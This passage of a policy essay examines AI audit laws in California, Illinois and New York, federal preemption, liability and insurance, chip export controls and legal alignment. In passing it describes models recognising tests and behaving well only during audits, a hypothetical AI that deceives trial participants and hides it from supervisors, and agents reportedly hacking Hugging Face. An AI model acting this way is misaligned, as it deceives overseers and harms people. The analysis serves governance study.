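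Under SB 813, a verification organisation could assess the danger directly by running its own hacking tasks on the released model. It might find that the model completes 55 of 100 tasks and conclude that the safeguards are too weak. The developer would not have to commission this audit or act on its findings. If a victim of an attack later sued, the fact that the audit took place would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

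### Whether auditors will be independent

Auditors want their clients to hire them again, so they have a reason to overlook problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

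Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but both let developers choose their auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that letting developers choose is a bigger problem than result-based fees. Illinois could fix this cheaply, because the state will already charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

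The prospect of a job with the client can compromise an auditor as much as fees can. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. The law is stricter about people who move from the client to the auditing firm. The firm may not assign someone to an audit if, as the client's employee, they had material responsibility for its subject in the previous 12 months.

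Competition between auditors could make leniency worse, especially in such a small market. If the five companies that Hendrix names are the only ones with a duty to buy audits, a firm that loses one of them loses a fifth of its possible mandatory clients. Hadfield and Clark's remedy is for the government to supervise the private regulators and remove bad ones. That works well for car accidents, which happen often enough to count. It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the clients of a strict verifier have a 1% chance of a disaster each year and those of a lenient one have a 5% chance. The probability that five years pass without a disaster is

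0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 for the strict verifier

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 for the lenient one

Most of the time, both would have a perfect record, although one allowed five times as much risk. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers in other ways, such as repeating some of their tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or giving them a model with known flaws to see whether they find the flaws. Either method would require some of the expertise that private verification was supposed to make unnecessary, though much less than testing every model.

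### Missing standards and limited access

Business groups also doubt that anyone knows how to audit an AI model. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The wording of the statutes partly supports this objection. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not for the safety of frontier models.

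The objection is weaker for the Illinois audits than for risk assessments. An auditor does not need to know how to prove a model safe to establish that a company skipped a test it had promised. But there is no agreed test for loss of control, so two competent verification organisations judging the remaining danger might reach opposite conclusions. California's answer is to have working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies identify standards. The resulting criteria are due by 1 January 2028, the day the duty to hire auditors starts in Illinois, so the first auditors there may have little time to use them.

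Auditors also need enough access. SB 315 entitles them to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but does not mention the model itself. A developer could argue that records are enough to check compliance with a framework. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even sending a model questions and reading its answers is not enough. Auditors with access to the weights and internal calculations can search for failures more efficiently, and can fine-tune the model to discover abilities that its safeguards normally hide. This access matters more as models learn to recognise tests, because their answers during an audit may then show only good behaviour.

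Developers reasonably worry that auditors could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the developer's premises or through an interface that allows deeper tests without handing over the weights. SB 315 allows auditors to work on the premises. AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they received, so readers can give less weight to an audit done without access to the model.

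### The White House accord

In September 2026 the federal government adopted some of these ideas without passing a law. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that Trump called the arrangement self-policing and planned to name someone to oversee it.

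The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks its promise by dismissing its auditor faces no legal penalty under it. State law may give the promise some effect, however. California already forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could therefore be fined up to $1 million.

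### Federal preemption

Congress could require audits nationwide, but it would have to decide how far the federal law displaces, or preempts, state laws. The law could set a ceiling, which would bar states from demanding more than Congress does, or a floor, which would displace only weaker state rules.

Technology companies have argued for a single national standard, with little success so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, and estimated that overriding state laws with federal law would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of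 that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

That argument may have merit for rules on hiring software or chatbots for children, which differ widely between states. It is much weaker for frontier safety, because only three states have comprehensive laws and those laws share most of their text. A company that meets the Illinois requirements will also meet nearly all of those in California and New York.

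In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office wrote in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The draft also allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, far above those in the state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the existing minimum requirements into a federal maximum.

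Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires independent audits, safety assessments and incident reports. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

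On 19 November, after the Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let states exceed the federal requirements, which the earlier version had set as a maximum. According to Lau and colleagues, she also wants disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month. She may not need his support to pass the bill in a Democratic House, but it could still be filibustered or vetoed.

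A federal floor protects stricter state laws, but it is not always obvious which law is stricter. Suppose the federal bill gave developers five days to report an incident and covered any break-in at another company, even if nobody was hurt. Illinois law gives them 72 hours but probably would not cover most such break-ins. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, or it could combine the shorter deadline from one with the broader definition from the other. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying which approach courts should use.

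Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if those rules are at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting and require comparable independent audits. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports. If they adopted the Illinois provision, a sufficiently strict federal law would give companies a single set of rules without displacing any state's law.

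## Liability, computing power and defence as alternatives

Licences and audits require someone to decide in advance how safe a model must be, and there is still no agreed test for that. Some policy analysts propose avoiding this decision by making developers pay for the harm their models cause, or by controlling the chips that train and run models. Others propose using the months before a dangerous capability spreads to fix whatever it could be used to attack, or building models to obey the laws that already apply to people.

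### Making developers pay for harm

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this negligence caused the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this rule is too lenient on AI developers. Courts consider whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would consider whether a developer had run the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. A company whose model passes those tests can therefore owe nothing for great harm it causes, even if the tests are inadequate.

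Weil prefers strict liability, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. The company that sets off the explosion pays for the injuries even if it took every reasonable precaution. If the same rule applied to AI, officials would not have to define an aligned model, and courts would not have to decide what counts as careful development. The developer, who knows the model best, would choose how to make it safer and would have a reason to look for methods better than the accepted ones.

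#### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Strict liability loses much of its force when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $100 million would cut that chance to 0.4%. The expected damage is

without the safeguard: 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

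with the safeguard: 0.004 × $50 billion = $200 million

The safeguard therefore costs $100 million and prevents $300 million in expected damage. But the developer can lose no more than its $2 billion, so its expected loss falls only from $20 million to $8 million. It would spend $100 million to save $12 million, so a company that considers only its finances will leave the safeguard out.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy insurance before release. The insurer can tell whether the safeguard works and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. If the damage exceeds the cover, the developer still loses its own assets.

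| Compulsory cover | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving | Is the safeguard worth $100 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million | No |
| $10 billion | $120 million | $48 million | $72 million | No |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million | Yes |

The safeguard starts to pay for itself when the compulsory cover reaches about $14.7 billion. American nuclear operators already carry cover on that scale, jointly about $16 billion under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. However, insurers have decades of accident records for reactors and almost none for frontier models. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the act as a model because it caps operators' liability, leaving the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks a cap is more defensible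 for reactors than for AI, since engineers know how to make reactors safe.

Insurance does not replace liability, because a company that owes nothing for an accident has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to experts advising California after their draft suggested that insurance could work alone. Compulsory insurance also brings back a form of licensing. A developer could not release its model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital, and Weil concedes that his proposal is therefore partly advance regulation. The insurer would need the same safety tests that auditors lack. However, it would lose its own money if it judged a model too leniently, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer risks losing a client by being strict.

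Victims may also pay for their own protection. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can leave people worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Liability insurance is expensive partly because it covers legal fees, and companies pass the cost on to customers. This objection applies most to common, modest injuries that health insurance already covers, and less to a disaster on the scale of the example, which ordinary policies would probably not cover in full.

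#### Punitive damages after a near miss

For catastrophes too large for any insurer, Weil would have courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which gives an expected loss of

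0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive a hundredth of that, $20 million, on top of the $100,000. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests diverting part of such awards to a fund for AI safety.

The award in this example is probably too small, because a developer pays it only if a near miss happens and somebody sues. If both happen after one such release in ten, the expected payment is $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The jury would have to award $20 billion for the expected payment to match the expected harm, and few companies could pay that. Weil recognises the general problem. He calculates that punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten.

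Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a large one. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would base damages largely on how closely the small harm and the large risk are connected, so that companies gain most from measures that reduce both. A jury would then need to know even more about a risk that experts cannot estimate well. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate this risk, at least implicitly, before a failure has revealed some of the model's faults.

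That is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but American law limits punitive damages. Courts usually award them only for malice or recklessness. Legislators could change that, but not the Supreme Court's ruling in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the Constitution forbids a jury to use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Almost all the potential victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would fall into that group. A penalty paid to the state might avoid this problem.

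The attack on Hugging Face resembles the near misses Weil describes, because nobody intended it and it could have done far more damage. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer, according to the news site CyberScoop.

Liability is weakest against developers in other countries. An American victim can sue a foreign company, but cannot easily collect if the company has no assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. He thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model. But the developer of a free model may have little money to pay damages, and nobody could sue it for helping competitors catch up and thereby pushing everyone to take more risks.

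### Controlling the chips

AI chips are much easier to track than model weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a few ordinary disks, and every copy works as well as the original. An advanced chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Industry concentration makes AI developers hard to regulate, but it makes chips easier to control because officials can start with a handful of suppliers.

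The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule against such rentals. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

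#### The threshold and the customer checks

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). The same applies to customers based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so the threshold corresponds to

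12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that capacity in linked data centres is added together. A company that rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at one site and 400 at a connected site therefore exceeds the limit.

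The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the checks extend to the customers' own business, because the rule covers non-Chinese customers that train models for Chinese companies.

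The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its operator then needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. Separately, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the sale.

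This is an export rule, so it does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain, for much the same reasons as the Fable 5 order's. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. The department's position is stronger than it was for the Fable 5 order, because the chips are plainly on the control list and the bureau treats a change in their use as a transfer of the chips themselves. Its claim that some past rentals were already illegal is weaker, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier data centres contestable.

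#### Smuggling

Chips are easier to count than model weights, but nobody has counted them well. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case that prosecutors said involved illegal exports, or attempted exports, of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

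A larger case is still unproven. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and says that some of the chips may have reached China. Inspections could settle such cases better than customs papers because inspectors can check whether the chips are in the data centre. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would let officials compare the two.

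The government has also loosened the controls itself. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption against certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the H200, which is more capable than the H100, among the chips Chinese buyers may now obtain.

#### Cheaper training

WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low. At the speed assumed earlier for the Kill Switch Act, 760 chips would need a little over two years to match the largest Chinese training runs. But developers can train a useful model with far less. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model behind R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. A Chinese company that rented 760 comparable chips could repeat that training in

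2,800,000 ÷ (760 × 24) ≈ 154 days

or about five months, without any licence. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that continued for two years, the same chips could do work that would once have taken eight times as many.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so a restricted country can match older models with less computing power and still remain behind. Companies also need chips to run a model for millions of users or to keep thousands of agents running. This is a good reply if the aim is to slow a national competitor, but chip controls offer little protection against criminals, who can download a finished model and rent a few chips to run it.

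### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments should use the delay before criminals get an AI capability to prepare for it, instead of trying to make the delay permanent. In her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Reproducing a capability becomes cheaper every year, so she expects attempts to contain it to fail eventually and comparable models to become available worldwide. Under her proposal, officials would not have to define alignment, but they would still need tests to recognise when a dangerous capability had appeared.

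For computer security, preparing mostly means finding flaws and installing fixes. Suppose selected defenders get a new model on day 0 and an open-weight model matches it on day 143, which was the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 by Anthropic's comparison. On day 20, the defenders find a flaw in the software of a hospital's infusion pumps. The manufacturer publishes a fix on day 90, and the hospital installs it on day 170. An attacker using the open model could find the flaw from day 143, so the hospital is exposed for 27 days. Attackers can also study the fix to learn where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. If an attacker's model can do this on day 90, the hospital is exposed for 80 days.

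Early access therefore helps only those who install fixes promptly. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows that the National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use. Two months later a program called WannaCry used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

The US government tried to speed up this work in the executive order that set up its review of new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, verify them, and decide which fixes come first. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security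 tools, including frontier models where appropriate, and to look for federal grants to support AI that detects flaws.

Confirming reports matters because a model can produce them faster than people can read them. The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer program used in billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws in early 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. If twenty companies use the same model to search the same program, the program's maintainers may also receive the same report twenty times. Counting the flaws that users had fixed before attackers had a comparable model would therefore measure the buffer's value better than counting the flaws that defenders found.

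A clearinghouse would also give attackers a new target, because it would hold a list of serious flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The National Security Agency, which is helping to form it, might prefer to keep some of those flaws secret and use them for spying. The government could reduce both risks by sending each report straight to the software's maker and setting a deadline for disclosure, but the order does not require this. Small organisations still depend on officials and AI companies to choose them for early access.

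Toner's approach works less well for dangers that software updates cannot fix. Preparing for an engineered virus means screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and producing vaccines, which can take years. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so governments have good reason to start before any model can help engineer a virus. If they wait for a test to show that a model can, a buffer of four to seven months will be too short.

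### Building models to follow existing law

Kolt and colleagues proposed "legal alignment" in January 2026 as a different approach to deciding whose values a model should serve. A model would follow the laws that would apply to a person doing the same work, whether or not those laws formally apply to software. For example, it would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product and would respect copyright when building a website. California's and New York's frontier laws make a similar comparison in their definitions of catastrophic risk, which refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

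If AI models were built to follow existing law, legislators would not have to write a new code of values, and companies would have less freedom to write their own. Courts have applied that law to far more situations than any company's specification covers. A model that followed the law could also restrain the officials who use it, for example by refusing to search private messages without a required warrant. Kolt and colleagues do not see this legal minimum as a substitute for regulating the companies that build models.

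The technical problem of making AI agents obey the law remains. Breaking into another company's computers was already a crime when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer could train its next model more thoroughly on criminal law, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to ignore the law.

#### Conflicting and vague laws

A model would also have to work out which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data, account details and contracts, and having the model look up the relevant rules in a database. This should work for an online shop that charges different taxes in different places. When laws differ only in what they forbid, the model could follow the strictest. It cannot do so when one country requires what another prohibits. For example, an American court may order a company to hand over emails that European privacy law forbids it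 to send abroad, and an AI agent collecting those emails cannot obey both. The safest design is probably for the agent to stop and ask a lawyer.

Vague laws cause trouble even within a single country. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from inspectors, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". The Supreme Court ruled for the fisherman by five votes to four, even though a fish is a tangible object. According to the main opinion, Congress meant only things that store information. An AI model applying this law might have reached a different answer if it followed the law's purpose rather than its words.

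Kolt and colleagues treat the choice between such methods as a design decision. They suggest giving models collections of earlier decisions to reason from, or the rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes. They accept that current systems cannot make the moral judgments that some legal theories require. The approach is still useful because most requests do not raise questions that divide the Supreme Court. In doubtful cases, a developer could make its model choose the reading that does less irreversible harm, though this would be the developer's policy rather than a legal rule.

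#### Unjust laws

Treating law as a minimum does not help when the law is unjust. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, and a model that obeyed it would have refused to give directions to someone fleeing. Chinese law also limits what chatbots may say about the 1989 protests.

Kolt and colleagues partly answer this by basing their proposal on rules that legitimate institutions make through legitimate processes, ideally in democracies. That would give a developer a reason not to build Chinese censorship into a model for users elsewhere. But an elected Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act, so a test based on how a law was made would not have excluded it. A developer could instead let its model refuse to help with serious abuses even when the law requires it to, as a conscientious employee might. The developer would then have to decide which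 laws count as serious abuses, and people would disagree about those decisions as they already do about companies' own specifications.
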